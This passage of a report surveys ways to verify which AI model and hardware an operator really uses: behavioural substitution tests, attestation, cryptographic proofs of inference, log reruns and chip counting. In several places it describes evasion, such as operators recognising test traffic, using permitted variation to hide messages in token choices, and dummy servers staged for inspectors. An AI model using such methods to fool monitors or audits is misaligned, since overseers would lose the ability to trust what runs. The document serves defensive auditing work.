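Extra queries help only if the tester knows exactly how an honest service behaves. In the 2% example, the only evidence is the difference between flag rates of 5% and 5.9%. If a new system prompt raised the honest rate to 5.9%, the same 5,000 queries would produce equally strong evidence against an honest operator.

Changes to a model's settings are common and can have large effects. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its settings, DeepSeek's Flash model failed at least 99% of tests under each of four moderate changes, one of which was an instruction to answer in lower case. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't tell a substituted model from a different prompt, an added tool or some other change in the serving software.

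The honest case is therefore a family of distributions, with one for each way the operator may legitimately run the model. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of permitted settings and $P_{M,g}$ is the distribution of model $M$ under setting $g$, the hypothesis of honesty becomes

$$H_0:\ P_{\text{served}}=P_{M,g}\ \text{ for some } g\in\mathcal{G}.$$

Gao and colleagues already did this on a small scale. They counted a service as failing only if its answers differed from the model's answers at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision.

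*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests can raise false alarms when they compare a service with only one of a model's legitimate configurations. Lu and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B honestly in nine ordinary configurations and applied six existing tests, each with a single reference setting. Every test gave a false alarm in at least one configuration. Three of them, including IRIS and the MMD test, rejected the honest service every time its reasoning mode was off. More testing made false alarms more common, because it also makes innocent differences easier to detect. When Lu and colleagues compared their own measurements with one reference setting, quadrupling the amount of testing raised the average false-alarm rate on open models from 23.7% to 37.0%.

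Lu and colleagues want a test to be both valid and complete. A valid test has at most a chosen probability, such as 5%, of rejecting an honest operator, under every permitted setting and however much testing the auditor does. A complete test detects cheap substitutes, including altered copies of the named model. (The completeness of an operator's declaration is a separate matter.) Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a test that accepts every operator is valid and one that rejects every operator is complete.

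The CertClaim test is for services that write and edit code. The auditor first lists the permitted settings, usually six to nine, and runs the named model on coding tasks in each. She then gives similar tasks to the suspect service. For each setting, she combines several kinds of evidence, such as how the model goes about its work and how it answers separate test questions, into one p-value. She rejects the operator's claim only if the evidence rules out every setting. A substitute model can't pass by matching one setting in how it works and another in how it answers, because all the evidence has to fit a single setting.

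CertClaim was valid in all 18 experiments, which covered eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. On average, it would rate a random substitute as more suspicious than a random honest service 99.2% of the time. None of the six older tests reached 77%. The comparison somewhat favors CertClaim because the honest services used only settings for which Lu and colleagues had calibrated it. Its guarantee doesn't cover an honest operator that uses any other setting or changes settings during the test.

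CertClaim also had trouble with models that blend the named model's weights with those of a close relative. Some of these blends changed the model's behaviour less than permitted settings did, so no test that looks only at behaviour could reliably distinguish them from the named model. This gives operators a reason to ask for a long list of permitted settings, because each one adds another way to explain suspicious answers. If the list allows 4-bit compression, a customer who receives a 4-bit copy is getting what was agreed, and that copy should pass the test.

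Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, handle the family of honest settings differently. A change of settings usually shifts all of a service's answers a little, whereas partial substitution adds a few very odd ones. Their test removes the general shift and counts what remains. It works through an answer token by token, using the tester's own copy of the named model. Let $s_t$ be the surprisal of token $t$, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. Let $H_t$ be the surprisal the model would produce on average at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance. The answer's score is

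$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

A typical answer scores near zero. The tester then adjusts the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, until the scores for the whole batch add up to roughly zero. She counts the answers that still score above 3, and rejects the operator's claim if that count is higher than genuine copies of the claimed model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In a batch of 200 answers, the limit was between five and eight.

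Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 real endpoints whose exact settings they didn't know, which is a tougher check of false alarms than Lu and colleagues' experiments. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, the test had at least 69% power with 200 requests in 13 of 16 cases. The MMD and rank tests, adjusted for the same range of honest settings, had no power in the cases where Mei and colleagues tried them.

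In one of the three failures, the substitute was the previous release of the named model. For long answers, the test detected the substitution 69% of the time when another company served that release, but at most 7% of the time when the model's developer served it, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. Both companies offered the same release, so the difference presumably came from their settings, which can hide a substitution as well as cause a false alarm.

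Services with known peculiarities were also left out of the 26 endpoints. One of these services, whose operator openly adds its own system prompt, failed 79% of the tests with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. A regulator would have to add that prompt to the list of honest configurations before testing the service.

Even a valid test produces many false accusations if a regulator uses it often enough. Testing 26 honest services every week at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 68 false alarms a year. The regulator could set a stricter threshold or repeat the test after each failure, but both require more queries.

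### Closed models and recognisable tests

All these methods need trustworthy answers to compare against. If a model is open, testers can download the weights and generate those answers themselves. Outsiders can't do this for OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models, because the companies don't release the weights. Lu and colleagues and Miao and colleagues get their reference answers for closed models from the developer's own service. That works for checking a reseller, but a test of OpenAI would compare OpenAI's service with itself. Mei and colleagues' test requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on these closed models.

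A tester can check whether a closed service has changed by comparing answers saved on one date with answers from a later one, as Gao and colleagues suggest. An auditor who saved thousands of answers on the day of a safety evaluation could use them to test whether the public is now getting the same system. She would need some assurance that the evaluation used the model the operator named, and she would need to know which changes the operator allows itself to make under a fixed name.

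The operator can also undermine a test by recognising the tester's traffic and treating it differently. The result then shows only how the operator handles tests. Cai and colleagues and Miao and colleagues both regard this as a serious weakness. It most affects fixed lists of unusual questions, such as asking a model to pick a colour 50 times, because ordinary customers seldom send them. Lu and colleagues found that invented coding tasks were easy to distinguish from normal traffic, while tasks from real software projects were almost indistinguishable from it. Realistic tests are therefore less vulnerable, though they cost more. This problem matters only for deliberate deception, because an operator that has made an honest mistake has no reason to single out testers.

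An operator that wants to be checked can make outside testing easier. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose that an independent auditor prepare a secret watermark for each model. The watermark makes certain words slightly more common in the summaries of reasoning that some services show beside their answers. The auditor can later check a summary for the right watermark without access to the operator's machines. But a correct watermark shows only where the summary came from, and the operator could have produced the answer with another model.

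### What the results can establish

If a service fails a well-calibrated test, the tester can be fairly confident that its answers don't match those of the named model under any of the settings she allowed for. But she can't be sure the weights are different, because a change in the surrounding software can in principle produce the same answers as a change of model, as Camargo proved. Fingerprints can suggest a likely substitute, but only among models the tester has already sampled.

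If the service passes, the tester knows that any difference was too small or too rare for her queries to detect. Passing a test with 99% power against a much smaller model is good evidence that the operator isn't serving that model to everyone. It is weaker evidence against a quantized copy, a close relative, or a substitution that affects one answer in a hundred. The result also applies only to the account, platform and dates tested, which matters when an error is spread as unevenly as Anthropic's routing bug was.

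Outside tests can establish more about some parts of the configuration than others. A tester can check filter F in the invented statement without statistics, by sending requests that F should block. If the service answers them, F is off or isn't working. If the service refuses, the refusal might have come from the model itself. A filter that acts only on questions about biological weapons won't affect the continuations of Wikipedia articles that Gao and colleagues collected.

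Outside testing can verify almost no claims about hardware. IRIS found detectable differences between 14 of 15 pairs of companies serving the same open model, but a tester can't infer from such a difference what equipment either company uses. No set of answers could show that model M runs on 10,000 chips rather than 20,000, or that the chips are at site S. The tester also can't test a model that the operator uses only internally, because she can't send it questions.

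## Can secure hardware or cryptography prove what was run?

A cooperative operator can provide much better evidence than the model's answers alone. It can run the model on a chip that signs a record of what was loaded, attach a mathematical proof to each answer, or keep a log that lets someone else rerun part of the computation. These methods check the computation itself, so a compressed copy that writes almost exactly like the named model is much less likely to pass.

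### A signature from the chip

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that can prove what software it has loaded. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it by ordinary means. Intel, AMD and Arm have designed TEEs for general-purpose processors, and NVIDIA builds them into its Hopper and Blackwell AI chips. The feature useful for checking deployment claims is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software and data loaded on it.

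Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies attestation to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps the model and its scoring rubric secret, because applicants could otherwise write to suit them. But a rejected applicant may want to know whether the agency really used the model and rubric it had approved. The paper is a proposal without measurements, but any hosted model would need much the same steps:

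1. The agency hashes the approved model, rubric, prompt template and serving software. It signs the list of hashes and publishes it in a log that nobody can secretly edit.
2. When the TEE starts, the processor hashes everything it loads and combines the results into one short code, the measurement $m$.
3. An outside verifier sends a nonce, which is a random number for one-time use. The chip replies with $\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(m \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{time})$, where $\|$ joins the items together. Certificates from the manufacturer link the signing key to a genuine chip.
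4. The verifier checks that the signature is valid, that the nonce is the one she sent, and that $m$ matches the published list.
5. The agency's software strips hidden text from an application and records hashes of the original and cleaned versions. The TEE runs the model on the cleaned version, then hashes the model's full input and its output.
6. The TEE signs these hashes and the output with a key that it created when it started. The chip's attestation vouches for that key, which ties the output to the measured system.

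The nonce prevents the operator from reusing old evidence. Without it, the operator in the invented statement could save an accurate attestation in March, replace filter F in April, and keep showing the March attestation. The signature on each answer is just as important, because without it the operator could attest one machine and answer customers from another.

An appeals board could check the signed record without seeing the weights or the rubric. It would still have to examine how the agency's software cleans the application, because that happens outside the TEE. The applicant can confirm the hash of the original file, but the board would need to rerun the cleaning program to be sure it hadn't removed a favourable paragraph.

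Ristea and Mavroudis point out that attestation makes a name stable by design, since any change to the measured system changes the measurement. But the measurement has to include everything that matters, which Camargo lists as the weights, the serving code, the sampling settings and any policy that filters or adjusts the output. If the operator runs filter F on a separate machine, an attestation from the machine that runs M doesn't cover F. The measurement also covers only what the TEE loaded at the start, so an auditor has to confirm that the approved software can't fetch new instructions later.

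Outsiders can learn little from the hashes unless somebody they trust has examined the files behind them. Cai and colleagues conclude that verification would require open-source serving software and some way to distribute or verify hashes of the weights. For a closed model, a safety evaluator could record the measurement of the system she tested, and customers could compare it with the measurement they receive. Bicakci warns of a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own list of approved hashes, and prefers an independent body. An operator that maintained its own list would have the same conflict, because it could approve a substitute for the tested system.

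### What a TEE costs and whom it asks people to trust

TEEs slow a model down only slightly when the operator sets them up well. Cai and colleagues served the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from one NVIDIA H100, with and without a TEE. With one request at a time, the TEE cut throughput from 117 to 99 tokens per second, a loss of 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to the load on a busy service, the loss was under 3%, although users waited 16% longer for the first token.

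Later measurements follow the same pattern. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found performance losses of 4–8% on the H100, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a similar trend on the newer H200. On the even newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of about 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so independent confirmation of the lower figure would be useful.

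Asad and Grunseid trace the slowdown to two causes. Each operation that the main processor sends to the AI chip adds a fixed delay, which matters less when the chip handles many requests at once. Encrypting the traffic between AI chips also takes longer as that traffic grows. The largest models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, so they could slow down more than a small model on a single H100.

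Attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in the chip maker. The verifier has to believe that the manufacturer has protected its signing keys and that the chip's built-in software isolates the TEE. Bicakci suggests using chips from several manufacturers when a lot is at stake. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation offers no protection against an operator that controls the whole attestation chain. Google designs the TPU chips it uses for AI, so a signature from one of them would not be independent of Google.

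*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that these attestation schemes also depend on particular chips and don't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, including TPUs, so attestations from NVIDIA hardware would cover only part of its traffic.

Researchers have also published physical attacks on TEEs. Chip makers designed TEEs largely to protect customers from a cloud company's software and staff. Physical attacks matter more when the operator suspected of deceiving a regulator owns the machines, because it can open them in private.

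Attestation covers only the traffic that passes through the TEE. A customer who requires a valid signature on every answer can be fairly confident that model M produced her answers. She learns nothing about answers that other customers accept unsigned, or about a model N on the next rack. The signature also shows that the chip is genuine, but not that it is at site S.

### A proof attached to the answer

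A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator convince anyone that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. It then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given prompt, so the customer doesn't have to trust the operator or the chip maker.

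This sounds as if the customer would have to redo all the work, but checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the operator states that $AB=C$ for three grids with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Multiplying $A$ by $B$ again takes about $n^3$ multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random list of numbers $r$ and check that

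$$A(Br)=Cr,$$

which takes only about $3n^2$. When $n$ is 4,096, this is over a thousand times less work. For example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},\quad r=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $Br=(17,23)$, and $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ are both $(63,143)$. If the operator had changed the 50 to 49, $Cr$ would be $(63,141)$ and the check would fail.

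A false $C$ can still pass if $r$ happens to hide the error. Proof systems make this very unlikely by working with remainders after division by a large prime $p$, which limits the chance to at most $1/p$. One recent system uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and draws the random numbers from a much larger set to reduce the risk further. More elaborate checks of this kind let the verifier work without the matrices, and random masking hides the weights. The random numbers come from a hash of what the operator has already committed to, so the operator can't choose numbers that would hide an error.

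Until recently, cryptographic proofs took far too long to generate for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered such proofs too computationally demanding to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

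Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released in November 2026. The developers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Maverick may not be the largest model with a provable version, because *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a DeepSeek model.

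*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. The only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, which is over 5,000 times faster, though the hardware may have differed.

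Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, according to Pogorelec. The headline speed is also easy to misread because it counts all the tokens in the request, most of which may be the customer's own prompt. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that by default each FlashProve proof checks only one output token, the most probable continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if the operator cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes as complete.

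Solberg built a competing system, Sable, so he has a reason to stress these limits. But *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different checking method, also describes FlashProve as proving the one token that follows a 1,024-token prompt, which takes 58.8 seconds. FlashProve reaches 110 tokens per second by proving 24 requests together.

Sable covers more of each reply but doesn't hide the weights.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
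|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion |
| What a proof checks | By default, one output token | Every output token, the random sampling and the point where the reply stops |
| Length tested | 1,024 tokens | Up to 16,384 tokens |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
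| Time to check it on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The cost figures use different baselines. Solberg compares Sable with his own serving software, while Anthropic compares FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used serving program. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. He also estimates that about 20,000 proofs that don't hide a closed model's weights would leak them, so Sable in its present form suits only open models.

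### The model in the proof is not quite the model in service

FlashProve and Sable both prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Operators normally use floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds after every step, and the two versions sometimes produce different tokens. According to Solberg, the most probable token in FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%.

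If each token independently has a 6.8% chance of differing, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token answers will match throughout. Song argues that an honest operator serving the ordinary model would often be unable to prove its answers, and that these failures could leak information about the model.

The operator could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to customers, as Solberg intends. Sable's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a school mathematics test. Customers might not mind such a small loss. But a regulator should treat the whole-number version as a different system, and the safety evaluators would have to test it.

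The commitment also has to refer to the right weights. If the model is open, anyone can download it and recompute Sable's commitment to check this. With a closed model, a proof shows only that an answer came from whichever weights the operator committed to. A safety evaluator could solve this by requiring proofs during her tests. If customers later receive proofs for the same commitment, they know they are getting the weights she tested.

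People who rely on these proofs have to trust the cryptography and the checking software. FlashProve's developers wrote machine-checked proofs of its main security guarantees. They also built two checking programs, one proven to follow the system's rules and a faster one for everyday use. Both gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formal version and the running code all match.

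### Rerunning a sample of the log

The simplest way to check a calculation is to do it again. The operator logs each request with its answer, the settings and the random seed, a number that fixes all the random choices made in generating the answer. A verifier with a copy of the weights then reruns some of the requests on machines she trusts.

The operator has to commit to the log before it knows which entries an auditor will choose. Otherwise, it could correct only those entries. To commit, it can hash every entry, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until a single hash remains. Once it has published that hash, it can't change any entry without detection. To show that an entry was in a log of a million, it has to reveal only about 20 other hashes.

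Suppose a share $f$ of the entries is false and the verifier picks one at random. It is genuine with probability $1-f$. If she picks $n$ entries independently, all of them are genuine with probability $(1-f)^n$, so the chance that she finds at least one false entry is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of the entries in a log are false and an auditor reruns 300 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. This chance doesn't depend on the size of the log, so 300 entries are as informative about a billion answers as about a million.

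| Share of entries that are false | Entries to rerun for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 16% (Anthropic's routing error in its worst hour) | 18 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.8% (the same error at the start) | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.03% (the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5) | 9,985 |

The last row shows a major advantage over black-box testing. A tester has to guess which requests trigger a hidden safeguard, whereas a random sample of the log contains requests that customers made. The operator also can't give the verifier special treatment, because it has already answered every request in the log.

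Repeated checks make small frauds risky. If the operator falsifies 0.1% of its entries, a verifier who reruns 300 entries has a 26% chance of detecting the fraud. If she reruns 300 every month, her chance of detecting it within a year is 97%.

The formula assumes that the verifier recognises every false entry she reruns. If she recognises only a share $q$ of them, $fq$ replaces $f$. The formula also weights every entry equally, although a few very long requests might account for much of the computing. If she cared more about the amount of computing than about the number of customers affected, she could pick entries in proportion to the computing they used.

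Rerunning 300 entries takes little more computing than answering 300 requests, which is a tiny amount for a large service. Access is the harder problem, because the verifier needs both the weights and customers' conversations. The operator would probably want her to work on its own site. She would then need some assurance, which attestation could provide, that the machines there ran the program she had chosen.

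The log also has to be complete, because a sample can't include exchanges the operator never recorded. Customers could help by checking that their own exchanges are in the log, but nobody outside the operator would notice if its internal use were missing. To detect that omission, the verifier would have to account for what the chips were doing.

### When honest machines disagree

Rerunning a model to check what was run is difficult because the same model doesn't always produce the same text. Cai and colleagues compared their own copies of two open models with several commercial services offering the same models, using 100 prompts and always choosing the most probable token. The outputs never matched exactly. One likely cause is that chips add numbers in different orders, as Cooper and colleagues showed. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that the rounding method and the treatment of extremely small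 numbers also vary, and that NVIDIA doesn't document many of these details.

A verifier can allow for small differences. In *DiFR*, she uses the operator's random seed and feeds the recorded answer into her own copy of the model one token at a time, so that one disagreement doesn't affect everything after it. Using the same seed removes nearly all the innocent reasons for choosing a different token.

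For example, suppose the operator's machine gives "yes" a probability of 0.6000 and "no" the rest, and the software picks "yes" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.6000. On the verifier's chip, rounding moves the threshold to 0.6001. With the same seed, the two machines pick different tokens only when the random number falls between those thresholds, which happens once in 10,000 tokens. A compressed copy that moved the threshold to 0.55 would produce a mismatch on 5% of tokens. If every token were like this one, 300 tokens would produce about 15 mismatches with the compressed copy and almost certainly none with an honest operator.

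In DiFR's experiments, 300 tokens were enough to rank a copy compressed to 4 bits as more suspicious than an honest service over 99.9% of the time. This is far better than the tests that use only text, which were often poor at detecting milder 8-bit compression.

However, a dishonest operator could exploit any tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that an operator could use the permitted variation to hide messages in its choice of tokens, modify its software, or process undeclared requests alongside the declared ones. Cankaya therefore wants the rerun to match bit for bit.

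One way to make reruns match exactly is for the operator to change its serving software so that it always adds numbers in the same order. *LLM-42* (2026) fixes the order for each position in the text. *EigenAI* (2026) also relies on exact repetition, which lets two people settle a dispute over an answer by checking whether their reruns are identical.

Alternatively, the verifier can imitate the operator's chip. Cankaya found that two common serving programs give repeatable results without special settings if the verifier has the right information about the original run and the software avoids certain operations. Cankaya then wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on different hardware. Because rounding errors are characteristic of the chip and software that produced the answer, a verifier could use them to check what type of chip ran M, though not how many chips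 there were.

### Proving only a sample

Sampling also reduces the computing needed for cryptographic proofs. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, waits for the answers, and only then asks the operator to prove some of them. If an operator had to prove one answer in every thousand, at 94 times the normal computing for each, its total computing would rise by about 9%. At one in ten thousand, the increase would be under 1%. *IMMACULATE* also avoids the whole-number problem by having the operator prove how far its answers are from the named model's. The auditor looks for a consistent gap across many requests, which rounding alone shouldn't cause.

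Song's FlashProve-Next samples steps within a single answer. The operator runs its ordinary floating-point model, commits to a record of the intermediate results, and proves that randomly chosen steps are correct to within normal rounding. If a share $\sigma$ of the work is wrong, $k$ samples catch it with probability $1-(1-\sigma)^k$, the same formula as for the log.

The proof needs more samples than the log because the operator can prepare proofs in private, discard any that would expose cheating, and try again. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts and wants to keep the overall chance of successful cheating below $2^{-40}$. If half the work is wrong, each sample has a one-in-two chance of missing the problem. With 105 samples, the total risk is about $2^{64}\times 2^{-105}=2^{-41}$. Song uses 105 samples for each of three kinds of check, or 315 in total.

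With these settings, however, an operator could skip almost half of the computing in every answer and still pass. Song, an independent researcher, argues that realistic cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, makes nearly all of the work wrong. Lowering the share that could be skipped to 10% takes 2,073 samples, and the proof then needs 6.6 times as much computing. The commitment includes hidden prompts and the sampling rule, but the first version leaves out separate models that screen the output, so it might not cover filter F. The full system has so far proved answers only from small models, and a proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

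*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that is faster but provides less certainty. The operator commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals only those along a sampled path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking takes 12. A single check covers a small part of the calculation. It also reveals some of the weights, so the method is a poor fit for closed models.

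*Maverick* has the customer's own computer check the server's matrix multiplications as they arrive, which requires no extra work from the server. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes, the customer's computer stores 3.3 gigabytes of data for these checks, including random combinations of the weights. Somebody has to prepare that data from the weights, so the method is easiest to use with open models.

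### What outsiders can use now

Attestation is the closest to ordinary commercial use. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model inside an Intel TEE and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. A customer can check the machine's attestation against that policy, although Microsoft decides which versions are approved. In 2025, Anthropic published a design for running models this way, but the design alone doesn't let customers check what was run.

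Customers of companies that host open models are in a better position, because anyone who can run the same weights can use DiFR to check the company's answers. DiFR has a free add-on for vLLM. The company has to share its random seeds but does no extra computing.

Proofs of inference are at an earlier stage. Anthropic has published FlashProve's code for anyone to use, but it calls the work "intermediate progress", and the published tests used Meta's model. The startup Attestable launched a commercial version in August 2026 with $20 million in funding, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The company described its results as alpha-stage. Its system currently handles up to about 16,000 tokens and does matrix multiplications in whole numbers.

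Customers can't yet use secure hardware or cryptography to check what the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey run in their main services. Ristea and Mavroudis write that attestation at commercial scale would need a key management system that doesn't yet exist for AI. It would also need the operator's cooperation, which customers can't compel.

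## How can claims about chips and undeclared computing be checked?

Attestation can't reveal an undeclared model N, so a regulator has to start from the hardware and work out how many chips the operator has, where they are, and whether the declared work accounts for all the computing they did. Some people who sell chips have been caught lying about them, but no AI operator has yet been caught lying about its own.

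### False statements about where chips went

The United States requires a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China, so what sellers tell manufacturers and officials about the buyer matters a great deal. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025), the scheme involved over $160 million in chips, a network of shell companies and falsified shipping documents. Prosecutors said the case brought the first conviction for smuggling AI technology.

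A second case is much larger, and most of it is unproven. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro: its co-founder Wally Liaw, a manager in Taiwan named Steven Chang, and a broker named Willy Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers, prepared false documents naming that company as the end user, and sent servers on to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

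When the manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas, including some for an audit in August 2025. They allegedly reused some of these for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing for that inspection, and prosecutors allege that the two used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The Department of Justice describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether it worked.

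Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The four counts included conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and Chang was a fugitive when the indictment became public. Sun's plea doesn't prove every detail of the indictment or anything against Liaw or Chang, so the story of the dummy servers is still an allegation.

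A Chinese national living in California pleaded guilty in January 2026 to conspiring to export AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). The Department of Justice has also announced charges over chips allegedly bound for China through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*).

The defendants were sellers and brokers, not companies describing their own AI systems. But "the servers are in this warehouse" is the same kind of claim as "on 10,000 chips at site S". Prosecutors allege that the defendants used replicas and stickers to try to convince a government inspector that the servers were there.

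### Counting and locating the chips

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways of checking on exported chips, all of which they think the US could put in place within about a year. In the cheapest, an auditor traces a random sample of chips through licences, invoices, carriers' tracking data and warehouse logs. They rate its effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and many chips pass through small resellers around the world.

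Records should work better for a large AI company that buys directly from NVIDIA or a big server maker, because the seller keeps its own figures and the operator can't alter them alone. But sales records give the total ever shipped and don't show which chips are in the operator's data centers today, and US export rules don't require most buyers to keep inventory logs. For Google's TPUs, the closest equivalent to an outside seller is the factory that makes them.

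On-site inspection gets a high rating, but it is the most intrusive method and takes a lot of labour. The inspector gets the inventory in advance, checks the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, and looks at the racks. After the Super Micro indictment, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that she also check the identity of the people showing her around, look for signs that someone has moved the stickers, and confirm that the machines work. If every server in a warehouse is a dummy, she will find one by trying to switch on any server. If a tenth are dummies, she has to try 29 chosen at random for a 95% chance of finding one, by the same formula as for sampling a log.

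An operator that knows when the inspector is coming can borrow or move chips. To counter this, Avellar and Grunewald suggest demanding at short notice that the owner send back a particular chip. They rate this as highly effective, but nobody uses it yet for export controls. Video inspections cost less than visits and get a medium rating, partly because AI can now fake the video.

Electricity use puts a rough upper limit on the number of chips. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 10,000 busy chips draw 14 megawatts. If the meter at site S shows 20 megawatts, the other 6 could power about 4,300 more. A low reading is less informative, because idle chips draw much less and an operator might generate some of its own power. Meters are already common, but measuring power use isn't among Avellar and Grunewald's ten methods. It may be most useful for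 finding sites that the operator didn't mention. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would use as much electricity as more than 10,000 American homes, so the local utility would notice it.

A regulator can also check a chip's location over the internet. A trusted server called a landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes $T$ milliseconds, the distance $d$ to the chip satisfies

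$$d \le \frac{200\,T}{2}\ \text{km}.$$

A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres if the signals travel through fibre. Radio signals are faster, so a cautious regulator would allow 750 kilometres. The operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away but can't make the reply arrive early, so a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby. A slow reply might only mean that the network was busy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine delays from several landmarks to estimate the chip's position.

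This is precise enough to tell many countries apart, but it can't distinguish site S from a building across the street. A chip that is switched off or still in its box can't reply. The method also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could answer for the chip from somewhere else.

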